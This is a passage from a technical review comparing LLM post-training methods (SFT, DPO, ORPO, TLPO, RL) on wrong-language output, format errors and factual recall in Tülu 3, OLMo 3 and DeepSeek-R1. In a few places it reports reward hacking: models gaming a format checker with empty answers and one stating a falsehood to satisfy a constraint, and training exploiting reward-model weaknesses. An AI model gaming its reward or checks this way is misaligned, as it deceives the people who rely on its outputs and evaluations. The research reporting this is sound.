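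Lee and colleagues trained two small models that were already instruction-tuned, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 billion). They define pass rates differently from Cohere. They count a sentence as Korean if at least 90% of its tokens are Korean, and the table gives the share of OLMo2's answers in which more than 90% of the sentences meet that threshold.

| Training of OLMo2 7B | $T=0.7$ | $T=1.0$ | $T=1.2$ |
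|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 46.0% | 0.5% |
| SFT | 99.7% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| DPO | 92.7% | 89.4% | 52.1% |
| ORPO | 99.7% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

Plain SFT did as well as ORPO at every temperature, although Lee and colleagues emphasize ORPO's success. SmolLM2 gave similar results, with SFT at 99.7% and ORPO at 99.9% even at the highest temperature. ORPO did teach the models to treat mixed-language text as much less likely than Korean text, with a larger gap in loss than any other method, but the larger gap made almost no difference to what the models wrote. Since ORPO includes the SFT loss, the supervised part alone can account for its result.

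DPO helped OLMo2 at moderate temperatures, but the model's score fell to 52.1% at $T=1.2$. Lee and colleagues didn't investigate why. One possible reason is that DPO doesn't necessarily make the preferred Korean answer more likely, so the model may sample other unwanted tokens at a high temperature. Lee and colleagues also didn't try SFT followed by DPO, the usual order, so their results compare the methods as alternatives.

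DPO did much better in a Slovene project where the rejected answers showed faults the model actually had. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) wanted to make GaMS-9B-Instruct, a Slovene chat model, a reliable English-to-Slovene translator. The model sometimes wrote in the wrong language, stopped partway through an article or added a heading such as "Slovene translation:". The researchers had it and a second model, EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, translate about 100,000 Wikipedia and news articles. When only one of the two translations was in Slovene, they made it the preferred answer.

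Such pairs made up 22% of the roughly 35,000 in the final dataset. Another 3% paired a complete translation with a truncated one, and 20% paired a clean translation with the same text under an unwanted heading. The remaining 55% paired a better translation with a worse one, as scored by the automatic quality metric COMET.

| Model | Wrong language | Truncated | Either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaMS-9B-Instruct | 9.5% | 3.5% | 13% |
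| After DPO | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| EuroLLM-9B-Instruct | 1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

DPO cut the odds of a wrong-language translation by a factor of about 17. Under the reweighting formula, a reward gap of only about 0.29 units is enough for that at $\beta=0.1$, the value used here. When the preference pairs clearly penalize a fault, preference learning can remove most of it without a new SFT stage. A general chat model might improve less, because this model had only one task. The test articles were also similar to the training articles, though the model had not seen them before.

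Better SFT might also have prevented the Slovene errors. Vajda and colleagues suspect that GaMS truncated its translations because its SFT data contained only single sentences to translate. They observed that wrong-language output was also rarer on short texts. They didn't test SFT on whole articles, which would have shown whether the preference pairs were necessary.

### Correcting one token at a time

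DPO and ORPO train on whole answers, so they penalize an entire Korean answer for one Ukrainian word, even if the rest is good. In the Samsung SDS paper *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the model only at the point in an answer where the error occurs.

Their method, token-level policy optimization (TLPO), lets the model answer a prompt and finds the first token in a wrong language. It takes the 16 most likely tokens at that position, continues each by three more tokens, and lets a program check whether the result is in a wrong language. Each candidate $t_i$ then gets an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

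$$A_i=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(t_i)\,\big(R(t_i)-\mu\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(t_i)$ is the candidate's current probability, $R(t_i)$ its reward, $\mu$ the average reward weighted by those probabilities, and $Z$ a constant that makes the advantages' absolute values add up to one. In an invented example with three candidates, a wrong-language word has a probability of 60% and two Korean words have 30% and 10%. Their advantages are −0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The Korean words' advantages have the same three-to-one ratio as their current probabilities, so the update changes the model's word choice as little as possible.

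Choo and colleagues tested four finished chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The pass rate is the share of answers with no words in the wrong language, and accuracy is the average over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They scored the models once with English words allowed, since abbreviations and technical terms are often in English, and once with English words counted as errors.

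| Method | Pass rate, English allowed | Accuracy | Pass rate, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

With English allowed, SFT removed wrong-language words as well as TLPO did, but accuracy fell by almost eight points. On school mathematics in English, the score fell from 78.5% to 59.4%. The examples came from Bactrian-X, a public dataset, and training on its answers probably overwrote better behavior that the models had already learned. Choo and colleagues applied SFT to finished chat models, whereas Cohere added multilingual examples to the original SFT data. The loss of accuracy is therefore evidence against using SFT as a late repair, but not against better SFT before preference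 learning.

The drop to 47.2% probably comes from scoring the same SFT models more strictly, since their accuracy is identical in the two settings on all ten tests. The models had learned to use more English words, perhaps from the examples. Choo and colleagues instead suggest that enforcing strict language limits through SFT makes training unstable.

Even with TLPO, removing English altogether lowered accuracy by two points. Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of +1 for an answer free of language confusion and −1 otherwise. The answers kept getting shorter, and the researchers dropped the experiment. A shorter answer has fewer chances to contain a word in the wrong language, so a reward for language alone can favor short answers. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose training rewarded only correct and properly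 formatted answers, mixed languages freely.

### The right language and a good answer

A pass rate measures only the language of an answer. A model that repeated every Turkish question in Turkish would score 100%, so the pretrained Llama 2's 98.5% does not show whether its text answered the questions.

In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) used GPT-4 to score models from 1 to 5 on staying in the right language and, separately, on answer quality. For Basque, they used Latxa, a model family adapted to that language. The pretrained version with a plain prompt scored 4.59 for staying in Basque but only 2.98 for quality. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised these scores to 4.89 and 3.99. The instruction-tuned version was hardly better at staying in Basque, at 4.93, but scored 4.57 for quality. Its largest advantage over the pretrained version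 with examples was in the depth of its answers.

Multilingual preference data can improve quality in this second sense. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started from Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which had received SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. For each prompt, one answer was machine-translated from English, and a multilingual model wrote the other directly in the target language. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. Both answers were meant to be in the right language, so the pairs mainly taught Aya to avoid the stilted style of translations.

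The researchers compared DPO with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores fresh answers from the model during training. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo rated the new model's answer better or worse than the original Aya's, averaged over all 23 languages; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Preference data | DPO, wins / losses | RLOO, wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% / 40.6% | 46.4% / 38.9% |
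| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8% / 39.1% | 54.4% / 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0% / 37.1% | 54.0% / 38.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2% / 39.0% | 53.4% / 37.0% |

With RLOO, replacing four fifths of the English data with Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese more than doubled the lead over the original model, and the 18 languages outside the training data benefited as much as those in it. Adding more languages or more data brought no further gain. The largest RLOO run got worse after half a pass through the data, possibly because training had begun to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. DPO gained more slowly but kept improving with more languages and data.

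The Command R experiment didn't include English preference learning after multilingual SFT, but the English-only Aya runs did. In the other 22 languages, the resulting models won slightly more often than they lost against the original model, by 42.9% to 40.9% with DPO and 46.3% to 39.3% with RLOO. If English preference data had made Aya answer many of these prompts in English, the judge would probably have favored the original model. Dang and colleagues didn't report how often the models answered in the right language, so a smaller rise in wrong-language answers could have gone unnoticed.

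## Tülu 3 and OLMo 3: the three faults across fully published training stages

Most of the comparisons so far depend on the figures that developers chose to publish. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, releases its models as they stood after each training stage, along with the data and code, so anyone can measure a fault that Ai2 did not report.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ai2 trained them from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 using SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the same recipe to Ai2's own pretrained models, and OLMo 3 followed in November 2025. Ai2 also publishes the OLMo models' pretraining data, so researchers can check whether a fact the model gets wrong appeared in its training text.

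Ai2 has released other models since OLMo 3, but OLMo 3 is still the more useful case here. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scores close to OLMo 3 before post-training (41.8 against 40.1 on a test of competition mathematics). *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) presents five small base models, which have no chat training to compare.

### The three stages of Tülu 3

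SFT used about 939,000 prompts and ran for two epochs. For DPO, several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 built preference pairs from these ratings using the same rule as Zephyr. It used a version of DPO that normalizes for answer length to reduce the usual bias toward long answers.

The last stage used PPO on about 30,000 prompts. Half of them were mathematics problems and half were requests with a constraint that a program can check. In place of a reward model, a checking program gives

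$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if it accepts the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the usual KL penalty applies. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. A correct answer that it can't find earns nothing, so this reward trains format as well as mathematics. An answer that fails to end within the length limit costs the model 10 points, which directly penalizes one of the format errors seen in Zephyr without SFT and in Llama 3.

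### Scores after each stage

Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, after DPO and for the final model, in that order. Ai2 did not look at the three tests marked "unseen" while developing the models.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (short questions about little-known subjects) | 29.3 / 29.3 / 29.1 | 48.6 / 46.3 / 46.5 | 55.7 / 55.4 / 55.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, multiple choice) | 46.8 / 56.1 / 55.0 | 55.7 / 67.9 / 67.6 | – |
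| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 / 84.3 / 87.6 | 91.1 / 93.5 / 93.5 | 93.6 / 94.2 / 95.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (56 kinds of exercise, unseen) | 32.3 / 33.0 / 35.4 | 49.7 / 49.4 / 49.8 | – |
| HumanEval (Python functions, ten attempts) | 86.2 / 83.9 / 83.9 | 92.9 / 92.4 / 92.4 | 95.7 / 97.2 / 95.9 |
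| BigCodeBench (harder programming tasks, ten attempts, unseen) | 11.5 / 9.5 / 7.4 | 12.2 / 23.0 / 21.6 | – |
| IFEval (25 kinds of checkable constraint) | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 82.1 / 82.6 / 83.2 | 82.4 / 85.0 / 86.0 |
| IFEval-OOD (52 other constraints, unseen) | 17.6 / 23.9 / 24.3 | 26.8 / 26.4 / 27.8 | – |

At the preference stage, TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 12 points in the two models tested on it. GSM8K rose at every size, by 8.1 points in the smallest model and 0.6 in the largest. MATH rose by about 10 points at 8B and 9 at 70B but fell by 3.5 at 405B. IFEval improved clearly at 8B, slightly at 405B and hardly at all at 70B. PopQA stayed flat or slipped, and HumanEval fell a little in the two smaller models.

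BigCodeBench has only 148 problems, so the results look more dramatic than they are. The 8B model solved 17 problems after SFT, 14 after DPO and 11 at the end of training. The 70B model went from 18 to 34 and then 32 over the same stages. Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages still improved performance on the harder unseen tests of reasoning and coding, but on coding only the 70B model improved.

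Reinforcement learning mostly raised scores on the tasks it trained on. In the 8B model, GSM8K, MATH and IFEval all rose by one to three points, while TruthfulQA fell by one. Ai2 trained the 405B model on MATH problems alone, and its MATH score rose by more than five points within 25 steps. DPO had just lowered that score, so part of this quick recovery may come from the model returning to an answer format that the grader can read.

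### Factual recall and truthfulness

PopQA scores barely change with any of this training. The 8B model stayed between 29.1 and 29.3 through all three stages, while the larger pretrained models scored 17 to 27 points higher. Knowledge of obscure subjects seems to come from pretraining, and neither SFT nor DPO added to it. Post-training can still remove or hide that knowledge, since Meta's own chat version of the same 8B model scored only 20.2.

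When Lambert and colleagues trained on larger samples of their SFT data, most scores rose but TruthfulQA fell. DPO then raised the TruthfulQA score by more than it had fallen. GPT-4o's ratings covered truthfulness and honesty, so the preference data may have favored true answers. Ai2 had also removed the TruthfulQA questions that were in an earlier version of one preference dataset. More SFT of this kind would be the wrong remedy if repeating misconceptions were the only concern.

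Neither PopQA nor TruthfulQA counts invented facts in long answers, the fault that increased during DPO in the Llama 2 70B experiments. In PopQA, the model gives a name or a date after seeing 15 worked examples, and TruthfulQA is again multiple choice. A third test in *Tülu 3*, HREF, gives some reason for concern. It compares models' answers with human-written ones and measures how often a model beats Llama 3.1 405B Instruct.

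| HREF category | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Hermes 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 58.8% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Fact-checking | 21.9% | 39.3% | 60.4% |

All three models come from the same pretrained Llama, so the differences must come from post-training. But in these two categories HREF measures how similar an answer is to a short human reference. A long, correct answer can lose to a short one, so Tülu 3 may be less accurate or just wordier. Ai2 reports only the final models' scores in these categories, so we can't tell which training stage produced the gap.

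### What the SFT data contributed

Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B SFT model several times, leaving out one part of the data each time. "Persona data" is Ai2's synthetic set of about 285,000 examples in mathematics, Python and instruction following. A language model wrote the prompts from the point of view of invented people. WildChat consists of real users' conversations with chatbots.

| SFT data | PopQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
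|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 29.3 | 46.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| No mathematics | 29.5 | 47.1 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 86.0 | 70.6 | 18.3 |
| No persona data | 29.4 | 48.9 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 | 18.0 |
| No WildChat | 28.9 | 45.2 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 70.1 | 20.8 |

Training without the mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score by 12 points and the MATH score by 8. The score on DeepMind Mathematics, which Ai2 had not used to choose the data, fell by 9. The model's learning from these examples therefore carried over to a different set of problems in a different format.

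The instruction-following examples did not carry over in this way. Without the persona data, the IFEval score fell by 19 points, but the IFEval-OOD score did not fall. Ai2 had built these examples around the same 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval tests, such as a set number of paragraphs. IFEval-OOD tests other constraints, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence or writing dates as YYYY-MM-DD. SFT taught the model to obey the constraints it had practiced, but there was little sign that the model had learned to obey instructions about form in general. A developer who knows which formats users will need can use SFT to prepare the model for them, but can't expect this to prevent errors in unfamiliar formats.

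The effect on code is small, and the test is weak. Leaving out the persona data removed 35,000 Python examples and lowered HumanEval by 1.7 points, but more than 100,000 other programming examples stayed in. No variant dropped all the programming data. (Lambert and colleagues also describe GSM8K as falling without the persona data, although their own scores show a slight rise.)

These differences are unlikely to be chance, at least in the average scores. Five runs of the full 8B SFT with different random seeds had averages within 0.3 points of each other, while leaving out part of the data lowered the average by 1.2 to 2.1 points. At 70B, however, three seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6, so small differences between large models are more likely to be chance.

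### Do the differences survive DPO?

Lambert and colleagues scored these variants only after SFT, so nobody knows how much of the 19-point gap on IFEval or the 12-point gap on GSM8K would remain after DPO. The report's other experiments provide only indirect evidence.

When Ai2 added persona-based preference pairs for mathematics and for code, neither set improved the skill it targeted, and the average score fell slightly. This suggests that DPO could not easily have replaced the mathematics examples. Preference pairs for instruction following did help. To build them, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt without one of its constraints, and the answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected answer to the original. Each pair contrasts an answer that breaks the requested form with one that keeps it, so DPO might have closed part of the IFEval gap.

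A larger set of preference pairs shows how weakly the ordinary procedure penalizes format errors. Ai2 added constraints to existing prompts, collected answers from several models and had GPT-4o choose the preferred ones. Ai2 then used a program to check the preferred answers in more than 66,000 of these pairs. Only about 26,000 met their constraints, so in most pairs the preferred answer still contained a format error. Training on only the verified pairs raised the IFEval score by just one point and slightly lowered the average score, and Ai2 chose unverified pairs for the final 8B mix.

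Refusals of harmful requests, which are outside the three faults, are the clearest case of an SFT effect that partly wore off. Removing the safety examples lowered the average score on six safety tests after SFT by 18.4 points, from 93.1 to 74.7. In the full model, DPO then lowered the score by 5.9 points and reinforcement learning by another 1.7, so much of the SFT effect remained at the end.

The missing experiment would cost about $550 per variant. Ai2 trained the 8B SFT model on 32 GPUs for six hours and the DPO model on eight GPUs for ten, a total of 272 GPU-hours, and *Olmo 3* uses a price of two dollars per GPU-hour for its own estimates. All the necessary data and code are public.

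### Starting from different checkpoints

Ai2 varied the starting point for reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, training one model that had been through SFT and DPO and another that had been through SFT alone. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT-only model had to move further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Models with a stronger start usually did better on the test problems.

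The reweighting formula from the first section explains the equal rewards. With a reward of 10 and $\beta=0.05$, the value for the final 8B model, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{200}$, so no realistic difference between starting models would matter at that endpoint. But real runs stop far earlier, and Ai2 picked its final 8B model from the checkpoints with the best MATH and IFEval scores, so the starting model can still affect everything the reward does not measure.

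There is no similar test in which DPO starts from different SFT models and uses the same preference data. Ai2 instead held the SFT model fixed and varied the preference training. The SFT model's average score was 55.7, and after preference training on UltraFeedback the average ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the algorithm and settings. Length-normalized DPO produced both the lowest score, with three epochs and the weakest KL penalty tested for that method, and the highest, with one epoch and a stronger penalty. The worst setting therefore lowered the average by almost nine points, several times the drop from leaving all the mathematics out of SFT.

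Too weak a penalty also harmed reinforcement learning on format constraints. With $\beta=0.01$, models learned to satisfy the checking program with answers that lacked meaningful content. Odd answers appeared even at $\beta=0.1$. Asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs, a model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, without giving a length. Asked to use the letter e 14 times, it gave a length of 15 centimeters and added that the letter appeared 14 times. The letter actually appeared 15 times, so trying to meet the format also led the model to make a false statement.

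### Ability or format?

A higher score after DPO can mean better solutions or, as with Ling's format round, solutions that the grader reads more easily.

Format errors can greatly affect MATH scores. Models often ignored the answer format in the worked examples, so Ai2 wrote a grader that looks for the answer in three different ways. This sometimes raised a score by up to 10 points compared with a grader that accepts only one form. DPO raised the 8B model's score by 10.5 points on MATH, measured with the lenient grader, but by only 0.7 on DeepMind Mathematics. The 70B model gained 8.6 points on MATH and lost 0.3 on DeepMind Mathematics.

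Lambert and colleagues suspect that formatting explains most of this mismatch. MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the trained models also used it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it wasn't required. This interfered with their reasoning and made the grader miss answers. If that is right, DPO may have improved the models' mathematics more than the DeepMind Mathematics scores suggest, or less than the MATH scores suggest. The scores alone don't show which, but someone could find out by reading a sample of the answers.

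The wording of a prompt can change which training stage scores higher, even though each model's knowledge stays the same. On the knowledge test MMLU, Ai2 tried two prompts that both asked for step-by-step reasoning and an answer in the form "Answer: X". The 8B model's score rose from 65.2 after SFT to 67.4 after DPO with one prompt, but fell from 62.5 to 57.8 with the other.

The same caution applies to reinforcement learning. Ai2 put the worked examples from its GSM8K evaluation in front of the training problems, and the MATH reward used the same lenient grading as the test. Part of the gain may therefore come from practice with the test's answer format rather than from better mathematics, though that practice is still useful to someone who needs answers in that format.

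Comparisons between different developers' models have the same problem. On DROP, a reading test, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 54.4 with 7 billion parameters and 34.2 with 72 billion, though the larger model is unlikely to be worse at reading. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models repeating themselves or not following the format of the examples.

Even so, format does not explain everything in the stage table. IFEval tests format, so a gain there is an improvement in following format instructions, at least for the constraints it covers. This skill can decline while chat scores rise, as it did in Nemotron, a version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that Nvidia tuned further on preferences. Nemotron's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 66.1%, twice the original model's, but its IFEval score fell from 88.0 to 79.9. Tülu 3 had constraint examples in its preference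 data, and its IFEval score did not fall at any model size.

### OLMo 3

OLMo 3 has several versions, including Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Olmo 3* reports gains at each stage for Think. Ai2 also trained a version by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT.

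The scores below are for the finished flagship, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B. Its predecessor, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, used the Tülu 3 recipe. HumanEval+ adds test cases to HumanEval, and IFBench is a later test of checkable constraints that IFEval doesn't include.

| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 37.2 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| MATH | 49.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 44.4 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
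| IFEval | 85.8 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |

Mathematics and code scores roughly doubled between the two OLMo generations, while factual recall fell by six points. The models also differ in pretraining, so post-training may not have caused the fall. But it fits the pattern in Tülu 3, where training greatly improved other scores but not PopQA, so better reasoning evidently doesn't supply facts the model never learned.

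IFBench results again show that a model can score well on IFEval without following other constraints as reliably. Qwen 3 met the constraints of 86.5% of IFEval prompts but only 37.3% of IFBench prompts. OLMo 3.1 has a much smaller gap.

Most of OLMo 3.1 Think's advantage on IFBench probably comes from reinforcement learning. The model has the same SFT and DPO as the original OLMo 3 Think and continues its reinforcement learning run. According to the news site Data Phoenix, 21 more days of training on 224 GPUs raised the IFBench score by over 20 points, so the original must have scored below about 48. This comparison is cleaner than any between finished models because only the length of the last stage changed. It shows that a model can still improve greatly at following format instructions long after SFT if a program checks each answer.

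For the Instruct version, Ai2 adjusted the lengths of the answers in the preference data to encourage concise replies, and the model's replies stayed short through reinforcement learning. Keeping replies short might also limit hallucination, since longer answers tended to contain more invented details in InstructGPT and Llama 2 70B.

In OLMo 3, pretraining partly overlaps with SFT. Ai2 included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the last part of pretraining to prepare the model for later stages. So even when reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, without an SFT stage, the model has already trained on examples like those used in SFT.

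### Languages other than English

The stage scores provide almost no evidence about wrong-language answers. Lambert and colleagues focused on English data and tests and left other languages to future work. The main comparison for OLMo 3.1 Think has no multilingual test either. One IFEval-OOD constraint requires, for example, every third word to be in French, but this only tests whether a model can mix languages when asked.

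Tülu 3's SFT data included 100,000 prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection. That is about 11% of the total, close to the 10% that was enough to keep Command R in the user's language. We don't know whether the Aya data had the same effect on Tülu 3, but anyone can check by running the Language Confusion Benchmark on the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints that Ai2 published.

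## DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models: reinforcement learning with and without a supervised start

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they learn to do this mainly from problems whose answers a program can check. Evidence from them therefore applies to preference learning only by analogy. Human raters and reward models can favor long answers or bold text, but a program that compares a number with an answer key doesn't. Still, both kinds of training use a reward to change a starting model, and developers of reasoning models have often skipped SFT, which developers of chat models rarely do.

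The best-known comparison is between two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone. R1 started from the same pretrained model but went through a short SFT stage, called a cold start, before reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning without examples

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how R1-Zero learned. For each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, the model writes 16 answers. A program rewards an answer for being correct and, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the final answer inside the required markers. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

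$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage, which works as in TLPO but applies to the whole answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

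R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also learned the required format without supervised examples, with a reward that checked the format of every answer. Zephyr without SFT, by contrast, had failed to learn when to stop.

R1-Zero did worse on qualities that its reward did not measure. Its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, probably because its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained mostly on text in those two languages. It also met the constraints of only 46.6% of IFEval prompts, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same pretrained model.

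### The cold start and the language reward

Much of R1's cold-start data came from R1-Zero. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek collected thousands of problems, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept those that were correct and readable. It filtered out repetition and mixed languages, then prompted DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the remaining solutions and translate the reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some examples in a conversational style and checked the output of a model that imitated those examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the exact composition of the dataset remains unknown.

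DeepSeek's main aim was to make the reasoning pleasant to read. R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person, and the developers warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The filters checked final answers, language and layout, but the developers mention none for made-up facts in the reasoning.

DeepSeek also changed the reward. During R1's reinforcement learning, it added a term for language consistency,

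$$r_{\mathrm{lang}}=\frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}$$

This score differs from the pass rates in the Command R experiments, which measured the answers rather than the chain of thought. A chain of thought with one foreign word in a hundred scores 0.99.

In the supplement, DeepSeek reports an experiment that separates the effect of this reward from that of the cold start. It took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's cold-start data and ran reinforcement learning with and without the language reward. The chains of thought stayed in a consistent language with the reward, but gradually mixed languages more over several thousand steps without it. The reward slightly lowered the model's score on a programming benchmark and left its mathematics scores about the same.

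DeepSeek carefully removed mixed language from its cold-start examples, but the model still mixed languages once reinforcement learning began. This was one small model, and DeepSeek didn't run a version without the cold start, which might have mixed languages sooner or more heavily. Even after a much larger round of SFT on filtered reasoning, the developers saw R1's chains of thought mix languages in the last stage of reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts were in several languages.

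The decline is surprising because, by the reweighting formula from the first section, a reward that ignores language should leave the ratio of mixed to unmixed reasoning unchanged. One possible explanation is that mixed reasoning was slightly more likely to reach a correct answer. The small loss in programming with the language reward fits this, though it is weak evidence. Another is that R1 drifted from its supervised start. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint, gives a KL penalty of only 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1 close to its supervised start for long.

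### How far the cold start deserves the credit

R1 differs from R1-Zero in much more than its cold start. After the cold start and a first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. Starting again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, it trained the model on the combined data and then ran a final round of reinforcement learning. The finished R1 therefore did not inherit the cold-start weights, and the cold start affected it only through the generated reasoning examples.

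DeepSeek published scores for each stage. SimpleQA asks short factual questions about obscure subjects, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start only | After first reinforcement learning | Second SFT, from the base model | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
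| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The fairest comparison is between R1-Zero and the model after the first round of reinforcement learning, since both went through similar training on checkable problems, though they differ in the language reward, the length of training and the maximum length of an answer. The model with the cold start scored 25 points higher on IFEval. Almost all of that advantage existed before reinforcement learning, which raised the score by only 0.3 points. A few thousand cold-start examples thus seem to have greatly improved how well the model follows instructions about form, and reinforcement learning on other tasks did not undo this.

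The factual scores show no benefit from the cold start. R1-Zero answered 30.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly and the finished R1 30.1%, so hundreds of thousands of supervised examples brought no net gain over reinforcement learning alone. Scores were lowest just after SFT and rose after each round of reinforcement learning, by 10.4 points and then 5.2. On the Chinese version, however, the final round lowered the score by 3.2 points.

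These are shares of correct answers. SimpleQA's grading distinguishes wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer, but DeepSeek didn't report the two separately. The model with only the cold start may have declined more questions than R1-Zero or answered more of them incorrectly, and only the incorrect answers would be hallucinations. DeepSeek didn't report stage-by-stage figures for mixed languages either.

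The last stage also included preference learning. DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers of comparable length, to reduce the bias toward long ones, and used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. When DeepSeek used it for longer, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The preference reward is probably responsible for much of the jump in AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6, but DeepSeek combined it with training on checkable problems, so the table can't isolate its effect on factual accuracy.

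Some of the faults remained after the full training process. *DeepSeek-R1* lists weak structured output among the finished model's limitations and notes that the model may reason and answer in English when a question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

### Twelve reasoning models on factual questions

In early 2025, researchers disagreed about whether reasoning models hallucinate more. DeepSeek had reported better SimpleQA results for R1 than for its ordinary chat model, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed that the order of training explains the difference. They sorted released reasoning models into those trained with a cold start and reinforcement learning, those trained with reinforcement learning alone, and those trained with SFT alone, usually on the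 output of a stronger reasoning model.

Each model answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA, an easier quiz, without any source text. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers. Each cell below gives the comparison model's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

| Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT and reinforcement learning** | | | |
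| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3, a chat model | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
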